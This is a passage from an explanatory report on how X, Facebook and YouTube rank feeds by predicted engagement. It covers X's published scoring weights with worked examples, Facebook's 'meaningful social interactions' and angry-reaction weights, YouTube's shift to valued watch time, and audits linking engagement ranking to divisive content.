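The first release came on 20 January, ten days after X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, it contained the formula's structure but not its weights, which were in a module that X left out. On 15 May, Musk's AI company, xAI, added a pre-trained model and a script that runs retrieval and ranking together (xAI, 2026). The formula's weights followed on 13 August, in a release that made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according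 to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

### From a user's history to a score

When someone opens the For You feed, X's default, one system fetches recent posts from the accounts they follow and another searches for promising posts from everyone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, reports that the two systems find a few thousand candidates, of which scoring keeps 50 and the feed shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a later safety check removes some posts.

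The scoring model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the company adapted it from Grok, its chatbot model. Its inputs include the user's recent actions and a learned profile of the user. For each candidate post, it predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it, replying, copying the link, muting the author or reporting the post. It also predicts a few quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The walk-through counts about sixty predictions per post, but other readers of the code count about half as many. Several of the predictions have a weight of zero.

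X then multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the August weights, and they match those in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). These are the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
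| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004, so ten seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like.

Here is how two posts might compare for one user. The weights are real but the probabilities are invented.

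| | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like** | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| **Reply** | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| **Copy link** | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| **Report** | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | 0.167 | | 0.243 |

Post B ranks higher because the replies outweigh everything else, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. B keeps its lead until its report probability passes about 0.0008, eight times A's. It would also lose its lead if the user were 0.18 percentage points more likely to press "Not interested" for B than for A.

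### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, so the ratio between two weights doesn't show how many likes one report cancels. Reports are on average over a thousand times less likely than likes. On the day of the August release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post". Others divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that the claim spread widely enough for X's engineers to add a correction to the code the next day.

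Because of that ratio, the large negative weight has much less effect than its size suggests. If an average viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.01 to the score. A report probability a thousand times smaller is 0.002%, which subtracts 0.0047, less than half of what the like term adds.

The number 468 is the ratio of like probability to report probability at which the two terms cancel for one viewer. If this person is more than 468 times as likely to like a post as to report it, the two terms together raise the post's score. Reading these predicted signals as observed ones gives badly wrong answers. Suppose a post has 400 likes and then receives its first report. If X added up counts, the post's total would fall from 200 to −34 and it would rank far down in everyone's feed. Under the published formula, the two terms still add about 0.018 points for a new viewer with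 a 4% chance of liking the post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it.

People who misread the penalty this way also miss that it varies by viewer, which matters for bridging. Suppose a platform is divided between Greens and Blues, and a post mocks the Blues. A typical Green has a 0.10 probability of liking the post, 0.04 of replying to it and 0.0001 of reporting it. For a typical Blue, the probabilities are 0.005, 0.06 and 0.004. The post scores 0.23 for the Green and −0.63 for the Blue, so X would show it to Greens and mostly keep it away from Blues.

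According to comments in the code that Antipov describes, a negative reaction on X mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Reports from Blues therefore do less to push a post down in Greens' feeds than they would if X subtracted the number of reports from every viewer's score. Protecting posts from organised mass reporting is a good reason for this design, which also spares Blues some abuse. But it gives an author little reason not to entertain one group by antagonising the other. A diverse approval signal would have to use both groups' reactions when scoring a post for either group.

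People make the same mistake when they praise X's weights. The weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like, but in the example above, post A gets fewer points from link copying than from likes because the user is far less likely to copy the link. According to a code comment cited by Foreground Digital, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it, so the weights alone don't show how much X values each action.

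### What recorded actions still do

Real likes and reports still affect the feed indirectly. A user's recent actions are inputs to the model, so someone who starts liking posts about gardening will get different predictions and different candidate posts. Everyone's actions also serve as training data, one of the uses Ovadya and Thorburn give for observed signals.

X counts negative actions for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, so a group that follows a link from a chat to mass-report a post should have little influence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still affect moderation or the training of the model, which are outside the formula. The restriction also doesn't remove the confounding in the log.

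Some counts do affect ranking directly. In the August settings, X could lift a post to around position 15 or 16 if it had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. This gives X some data on posts that its model might otherwise never show.

### Adjustments before and after the sum

One adjustment changes a weight before the predictions are added up. In July X began to favour posts by mutual follows (people who follow each other). Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this change should not have been necessary. In the August code, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follow. If post A came from a mutual follow, it would score 0.467 and easily beat B. Because the weight multiplies the probability of a reply, the increase adds almost nothing to the score of a post by a mutual follow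 whom the user never answers.

Other adjustments follow the sum, apart from the lift for new posts:

- If the sum is negative, X compresses it into a narrow band just above zero. The post ranks below every post with a positive sum, but the bad posts keep their order among themselves.
- X marks down repeated posts by one author. The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher, so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%.
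- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The same discount applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow.
- A final pass trades some score for variety, so that neighbouring posts are less alike.

If B came from a stranger it would drop to 0.182, still ahead of A at 0.167.

None of these steps measures whether people who usually disagree both approve of a post. The variety pass might show a user more viewpoints, but it compares posts by similarity, and two dissimilar posts can insult the same people.

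A separate filter can remove a post whatever its score. It uses labels for spam, insults, incitement to hatred and much else, and applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These labels are the closest thing in the public code to the content classifiers that Ovadya and Thorburn list as bridging signals. But they work as a cut-off, so a post that narrowly avoids the hatred label scores no lower than a gracious one with the same predicted engagement.

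### How the weights have changed

Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, soon after Musk bought the company. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the release lacked key parameters and the trained model. The weights appeared in a separate machine-learning repository, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* warns that the values in use may have differed. PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the author engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

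The NYU centre repeated a claim that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the 13.5 in the later list. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter changed the file soon after the release, which may explain the difference. The claim is also an early case of the 468 error, because those weights multiplied predictions too.

With the 2023 weights, and ignoring copied links, post B would have scored higher than post A, at 0.65 to 0.28. The newer formula favours replies less strongly, at least for posts by people who aren't mutual follows. But the two sets of weights belong to different models, and a weight is hard to interpret without the predictions it multiplies.

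Musk promised regular updates to the 2023 code, but few followed, and Social Media Today criticises X for breaking the promise. X has done better with the 2026 repository. By one outside reader's account of the later releases, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. Relative to a like, however, the penalty shrank from 86 times the weight to about 79 times, because the weight on a like rose proportionally faster, from 0.5 to 0.708. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so the widely quoted ratio of 468 likes to one report would now be about 331. Post B would still score higher than post A, by 0.251 to 0.187.

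X may also adopt the models Musk described in October, which better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X hasn't explained the rollout or how these predictions would be weighted relative to the existing ones. Reading to the end may be a better sign of interest than a quick like, but it is still engagement, and people also finish articles that make them angry.

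### Posts that fish for replies

A formula that rewards predicted replies gives people a reason to write posts that ask for replies. X also shares revenue with creators, and *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July X was using Grok to remove accounts from that programme if they solicited engagement.

In November X added labels to its ranking code that Grok assigns to posts pushing people to reply, share or click. If a post has the reply label, its predicted replies don't count towards its position in the home feed, according to X's description. The share and click labels work the same way. X initially left the feature switched off, but since a release in early December the public code has looked up the labels for the top 200 candidates whenever it builds a feed.

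The public code does not include the last switch, inside the ranking step, so it is unconfirmed whether labelled posts lose the points. The feature is probably on, because X would have little reason to look up 200 labels each time and then ignore them, but this is a guess about the company's behaviour.

If it is on, the effect can be large. Without its reply points, post B in the example falls from 0.243 to −0.057, into the band reserved for bad posts. The labels probably make a predicted reply a better sign of real conversation, but not a sign of trust, because a contemptuous post that never asks for replies can attract hundreds of them and keep all its points.

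The December code reportedly also contains a signal that X calls "negativity", which is switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post has more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The signal would use observed counts rather than predicted ones, but it is a heuristic, since people repost missing-person appeals and good news as well as attacks.

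### Predicted, and at best heuristic

In Ovadya and Thorburn's terms, almost every signal in X's sum is predicted and, for bridging, at best heuristic. Some, such as a low chance that the user will mute the author, might correlate with bridging, but others, such as a high chance of a reply, could easily correlate with division.

When X released the January code, its engineers said they had removed every hand-built feature and most heuristics from the system. They used "heuristics" to mean hand-written rules about what makes a good post. The transformer replaced those rules, but its predictions are still heuristics for bridging.

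The model scores each candidate post separately, so the predictions for one post don't depend on the others. This lets X store scores and reuse them for three minutes. But the scores can't account for what a post displaces, so they can't capture the effect of showing it.

X seems to have some of the tools for measuring effects. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a function that sorts each pair of post and viewer into one of 100 fixed groups, so that X can withhold posts from a chosen percentage of viewers as an experiment. The default percentage is zero. The feed also has a slot for surveys, at position 12. X could in principle withhold a post, or more realistically a category of posts, from a random few of the people due to see it, and later ask both them and the people who saw it how they feel about the other political party. Nothing in the public code suggests that X does this.

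### What the code cannot show

Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published, as several Slashdot readers immediately pointed out. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check whether it does, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Even if the match is exact, a post's score depends on the model's predictions as well as the formula, and X has not published the trained parameters of its live model. Anyone can run the ranking code on a smaller model or made-up data, but they can't look up the predicted probability that a particular Republican will reply to a particular Democrat's post. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also doubts that partial publication brings much clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear. Audits such as the one in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) can at least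 record what the feed shows.

Code also can't show how the feed affects its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted of the 2023 release that multiplying a post's score doesn't multiply its reach by the same factor, and that only A/B tests would show the effect of a change. The code shows even less about effects on trust and animosity, which aren't in the formula. Evidence on those has to come from trials such as the one described by Nature Asia (2026), which randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed.

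## Company records: engagement measures that failed, and what was tried instead

Platforms can run A/B tests, which outsiders reading X's code can't, but they seldom publish the results. Most of what the public knows about Facebook's tests comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) puts their number at more than 1,300.

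The leaked Facebook documents describe tests larger than any academic could run, but they include only what one employee copied. Many are posts on an internal network where staff floated ideas and argued. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, which draws on a former member of Facebook's safety staff, warns that this "posting culture" makes the leak easy to misread. YouTube's history comes mostly from the company's own blog, so it is probably more favourable to the company.

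### YouTube: clicks, watch time, then surveys

In 2011 YouTube picked recommended videos largely by how many clicks they got, using clicks as a proxy for how much people would enjoy them. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel.

In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it shows the match, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about it, and the next few clicks lead to similar videos. A system that counts clicks would record each of these as a success. Creators had realised this, and YouTube admitted in 2012 that its system had rewarded them for exploiting it, giving "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

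In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the main ranking factor instead of views, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider, later data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that they were watching for longer. YouTube would presumably have reversed the change if it had still been judging changes by views.

Watch time led some creators to shorten their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others to pad theirs, though YouTube advised against both. Viewers also spent time on videos they later regretted watching. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. More recently, Todd Beaupré,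 a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, made the same point about watch time, describing a viewer who stays to the end of a video waiting for a payoff that never comes.

Star ratings are less informative than they look because people rarely give anything below a four, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). This is why one YouTube survey offered a scale that ran from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". The paper reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

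YouTube acknowledges that viewers can also be delighted with false videos, such as flat-earth videos. For news and information, it adds classifiers trained on human evaluators' judgments. After it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

Companies disagree about whether borderline content is especially engaging. YouTube says it has seen no evidence of this, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos about the shape of the Earth. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. YouTube's figure is weak evidence, since a video's views depend on how often the system recommends it. A better test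 would compare how people react to borderline and other videos once they have seen them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and writing fewer posts of their own. The company responded with a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which it used to rank posts and to judge its own success. Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 and said the aim was to bring friends and family closer together and improve people's well-being, even if they spent less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff also wanted, less publicly, to stop the decline in engagement.

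CNN's Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had roughly five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was still worth 9 points. Six such comments from quarrelling strangers earned 54 points, so they outscored 50 likes from friends if interactions between friends counted in full.

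Facebook had a little over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than how they interacted. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with no added text five times as many points as a like.

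The company also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many extra posts their authors then wrote. This gave the weights some causal support, which is rare for a ranking formula, but the experiments measured the effect on how much people post. The weights were only a heuristic guide to well-being or closer relationships.

MSI did well by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found no difference in general well-being between users who had the MSI changes and a group that had gone without them for six months.

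The first loud complaint came in autumn 2018, when Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that its new ranking favoured his company's most divisive work. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher then looked at BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that links with more negative comments also got more clicks.

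Political parties had similar complaints. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

These accounts are some of the only direct evidence that ranking changes what people write, but they should be treated with some caution. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had reason to dislike the algorithm, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame Facebook. But admitting to a feed that is 80% negative makes a party look bad, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

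Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divides had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that MSI rewarded people for making those divisions worse. A spokeswoman told Metz that the score was no "sea change", because Facebook had already ranked on likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested it three times before launch.

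### The angry reaction

The weight on one emoji shows how slowly a known problem with a signal can get fixed. Facebook introduced its emoji reactions as a richer alternative to the like, and reasoned that someone who takes the extra step of choosing one has probably had a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced what happened to the weights:

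| | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| **2017** | 5 | 5 |
| **2018** | 4 | 4 |
| **Early 2020** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Autumn 2020** | 0 | 2 |

A strong response to a post doesn't always mean the user wanted to see it. Zuckerberg once suggested that users press "angry" to show they disliked something, although this made Facebook show them more of it. Critical comments had the same effect, and according to an internal document reported by CBS News, users who commented to complain about a post didn't realise that the system would count this as meaningful engagement.

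In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. That summer, staff proposed cutting the ranking weight of an angry reaction to that of a like or to zero. Managers decided against this at the last minute because they didn't want to treat some emotions as worth more than others. The company set the weight to zero in 2020. In making that decision, it asked its communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

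Some commentators thought the press had made too much of the weight given to angry reactions. Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight, five points, and that people used it about 25 times as often, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. Angry reactions would come to about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion for ordinary likes, so they can't have accounted for much of the average post's score.

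But ranking depends on differences between posts, and the angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that Facebook was trying to limit. After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. Facebook also changed other weights and stopped counting one-character comments at about the same time, so cutting the angry reaction's weight may not be the only cause. Facebook had hesitated for three years before making the cut, and the delay doesn't seem to have protected anything the company could measure.

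Large weights also weakened Facebook's other defences. It usually penalised a post that looked harmful by halving its score. A typical score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that some posts reached a billion, which was enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving.

### Predicted comments and shares downstream

Facebook's researchers worried most about "downstream MSI", a feature that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next. A user could therefore see a post because of how strangers further along the chain would probably react. Staff had noticed that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

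Early tests showed that cutting this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to all posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That was a hard condition to meet, because removing a prediction of comments and shares will usually reduce comments and shares, which are what MSI counted. The fix would be judged by the same measure that staff said had gone wrong. Zuckerberg's position makes more sense if MSI was a good proxy for how much people valued Facebook, but in repeated staff surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

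Limiting the change to political and health posts also required software that could recognise them. In a leaked plan, Facebook staff proposed removing the downstream-sharing term for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the classifier missed so much political content there.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. According to Iyer, who spent over four years at Facebook working on its effects on society, the company later reduced the influence of comments and shares for all content after finding that removing some engagement incentives cut bullying reports, views of misinformation, and violent or graphic content.

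### Predicting what users would call "bad for the world"

Facebook also surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with very high reach were more likely than others to be called bad. According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), the company then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and lowered those posts' scores.

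The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users opened Facebook less often. According to the internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it did not measurably reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions.

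Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell, so nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the company turned down a large improvement to avoid a trivial loss. The fall could also have been temporary, like YouTube's brief loss of watch time when it demoted tabloid videos.

Even the strong version might not have been a bridging signal, because pooled answers to "is this bad for the world?" measure majority disapproval. On the platform with 80 Greens and 20 Blues, a model that predicts the average answer would mostly demote what Greens dislike. Former employees have also said that Facebook chose the wording because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation, which let it demote misinformation and justify this as what users wanted.

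### The case for predicted engagement

Despite these examples, nearly every large platform still ranks mainly on predicted engagement. The main reason is that people use such feeds more. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back.

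In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days without ranking and was still falling when the test ended. Accounts of what is probably the same test, such as Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline*, report that people hid 50% more posts and that Facebook made more money from ads. Short-term revenue therefore can't be the whole explanation for ranking. In 2020, three months of a mostly chronological feed reduced average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

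*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) estimates that engagement ranking raises daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99% in the long run. There is less public evidence for the daily-user range, because the published results cover time spent and posts seen, and neither of the Facebook tests reported the effect on daily users. Still, staff at competing companies describe the same pattern, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about the number they watch most closely.

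These experiments compare a chronological feed with the company's normal system, which includes quality scores, spam penalties and much else, so the gain can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone. They also measure only the effects on viewers. Authors whose posts reach fewer people might post less, which would affect users in both groups.

The experiments show that engagement ranking as practised is good at keeping users, but that goal may conflict with bridging. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, from what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse and extremely partisan politics. Both get a lot of engagement. Demoting clickbait tends to bring people back more often, because clickbait disappoints them, but demoting sensitive content often has the opposite effect.

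This would explain why YouTube could stop optimising for clicks and still benefit, while Facebook lost sessions when it demoted posts considered "bad for the world". It also suggests that platforms' success against clickbait is little evidence of whether bridging would make up for any engagement it loses, because a contemptuous post about the other party often gives its readers what they came for. Any loss may be small, however. Cunningham estimates that limiting sensitive content typically changes retention by around 0.1% or less, and removing the weight on angry reactions apparently caused no loss.

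### Quality scores and surveys

Workshop participants generally believed that adding a quality score to the ranking formula keeps more users in the long run. The public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite is mainly YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms, where the short-run and long-run effects had opposite signs. Cunningham's 2023 note has a formula for how much weight quality should get. Let e be a post's predicted engagement and q its quality, both in standard deviations. The best estimate of how much the post helps to keep the user is

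retention value = [(a − c × b) × e + (b − c × a) × q] / (1 − c²)

Here a is the correlation of engagement with retention value, b is the correlation of quality with retention value, and c is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2. If engagement and quality are unrelated, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. If c is −0.3, meaning that more engaging posts tend to be lower in quality, the weights become 0.51 and 0.35. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to give quality more weight, even for a company that cares only about keeping users.

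Many platforms and several of Facebook's internal analyses reported a negative relationship between quality and engagement. This is hard to establish because, if a feed penalises low-quality posts, the only low-quality posts that get through are those with very high predicted engagement. Low quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool of posts.

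Surveys about single posts are the other main alternative. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used models that predict the answers, but companies that attend a workshop on the subject may not be typical. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that such surveys are "far from pervasive" as ranking signals. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they account for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may be useful across millions of posts but are unreliable for any single post.

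In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the question "is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But Cunningham says that people often rate misinformation as "worth my time", so the result may depend on the topic or the details of the model. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

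Facebook had some success with negative feedback too. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but a model could predict dislike from small actions, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. When the company used this model in ranking, users' ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. This is one of the few published results in which a ranking change improved something close to the quality of political conversation, though it improved users' opinion of the posts and may not have improved their opinion of each other.

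### Comments that both sides liked

Facebook also tested a signal of the kind Ovadya and Thorburn recommend. In 2020 its researchers looked at ranking comments by diverse engagement, meaning positive reactions from people with different politics. They concluded that comments with diverse engagement tended to have "much higher quality" than comments popular with one side. The language was more friendly, helpful and respectful, and people engaged less with bullying comments.

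Thorburn and Ovadya add in *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023) that comments with diverse engagement were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues give percentages, so the public does not know how large the difference was.

Part of it may also come from who reports comments. If people mostly report comments by their political opponents, a comment that opponents like will get few reports whatever it says. The findings about language are better evidence, because a friendly tone isn't just another measure of who approved. But they are evidence about the comments, not about readers' trust, so diverse engagement remains a heuristic here, though a promising one.

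### Few measurements of attitudes

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,400 people in each group, which is a large sample for a university but not for Facebook. Facebook's survey about MSI included 100,000 people and could have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD if they were split into two equal groups.

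Facebook studied polarization, and the leaked papers include an internal survey to measure it. But according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), senior executives largely shelved the company's research on division and weakened or blocked attempts to act on it. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, argued that efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic".

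Small effects in a company's tests may also understate the overall effect of its ranking. If a Polish party writes angrier posts because of the algorithm, users in both the test group and the comparison group can see them, so the difference between the groups won't reflect that harm.

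## Surveys and audits: what engagement ranking shows and what users say they want

In an audit, researchers who can't run a platform's A/B tests ask users to install a browser extension that records what the feed shows them, then ask the users what they think of it.

### Twitter's feed and a chronological one

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the audit most relevant to bridging. It covers Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and used an extension to copy the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each user, hiding the tweets while it did so. At the same time, they fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. Many took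 part more than once, so there were 1,730 completed surveys.

The comparison is between feeds for the same user at the same moment, so the differences can't come from different kinds of people choosing different feeds. But Twitter's ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, so the comparison covers how Twitter selected tweets as well as how it ordered them.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD (the spread across users' chronological feeds). Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. Tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more often hostile towards the opposite political side, both by 0.24 SD. The share of tweets with such hostility rose from about 8.5% to 11.6%, or roughly one more hostile tweet in every 32. GPT-4, a language model, rated the same tweets and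 gave similar results, which suggests that readers weren't just imagining anger in their opponents' posts.

Readers of the engagement feed reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness (0.12 SD) and anger (0.27 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms keep users coming back.

The survey also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. They still tended to want those political tweets. On a scale where "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the engagement feed's political tweets averaged about 0.47, compared with 0.52 for the chronological feed's.

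The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

### Feeling worse after a tweet

After reading tweets from the engagement feed, people said they felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD, and better about their own, by 0.08 SD. This design can't establish that the feed increases affective polarization, because everyone read both sets of tweets in one sitting, instead of separate groups each using one feed for, say, a month.

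The measure itself is also weak. For each political tweet, the survey asked how it made the reader feel about people on the left and on the right, with answers from "much worse" to "much better". In potential-outcomes terms, readers had to imagine Y(not shown), how they would feel if they hadn't seen the tweet, and report the difference. Someone who already despises the other party may well answer "much worse" even if the tweet didn't change how they feel.

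Researchers can't add up users' answers about individual posts to get the effect of a month's scrolling. The tenth insult of the day may have no further effect, or one memorable post may matter more than twenty-nine others. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether the changes they found persist, and note that a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on affective polarization. Measuring lasting effects requires assigning people to different feeds and surveying them later. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this over seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

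Like companies' own tests, the audit could also understate the effects of engagement ranking, because any angrier tweets that people write to suit the algorithm appear in both feeds. The algorithm influences whom people follow too, so the chronological feed doesn't show what Twitter would be like without ranking.

### Values, replies and "ragebait" on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examines why people's X feeds differ from what they want. It uses the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024. The study measured values rather than anger, although press reports described it as a study of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry).

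The researchers used a standard list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Participants answered a questionnaire about their own values, and a language model trained on human judgments rated which values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made posts from accounts a user followed more likely to appear in that user's For You feed. X tended to amplify posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

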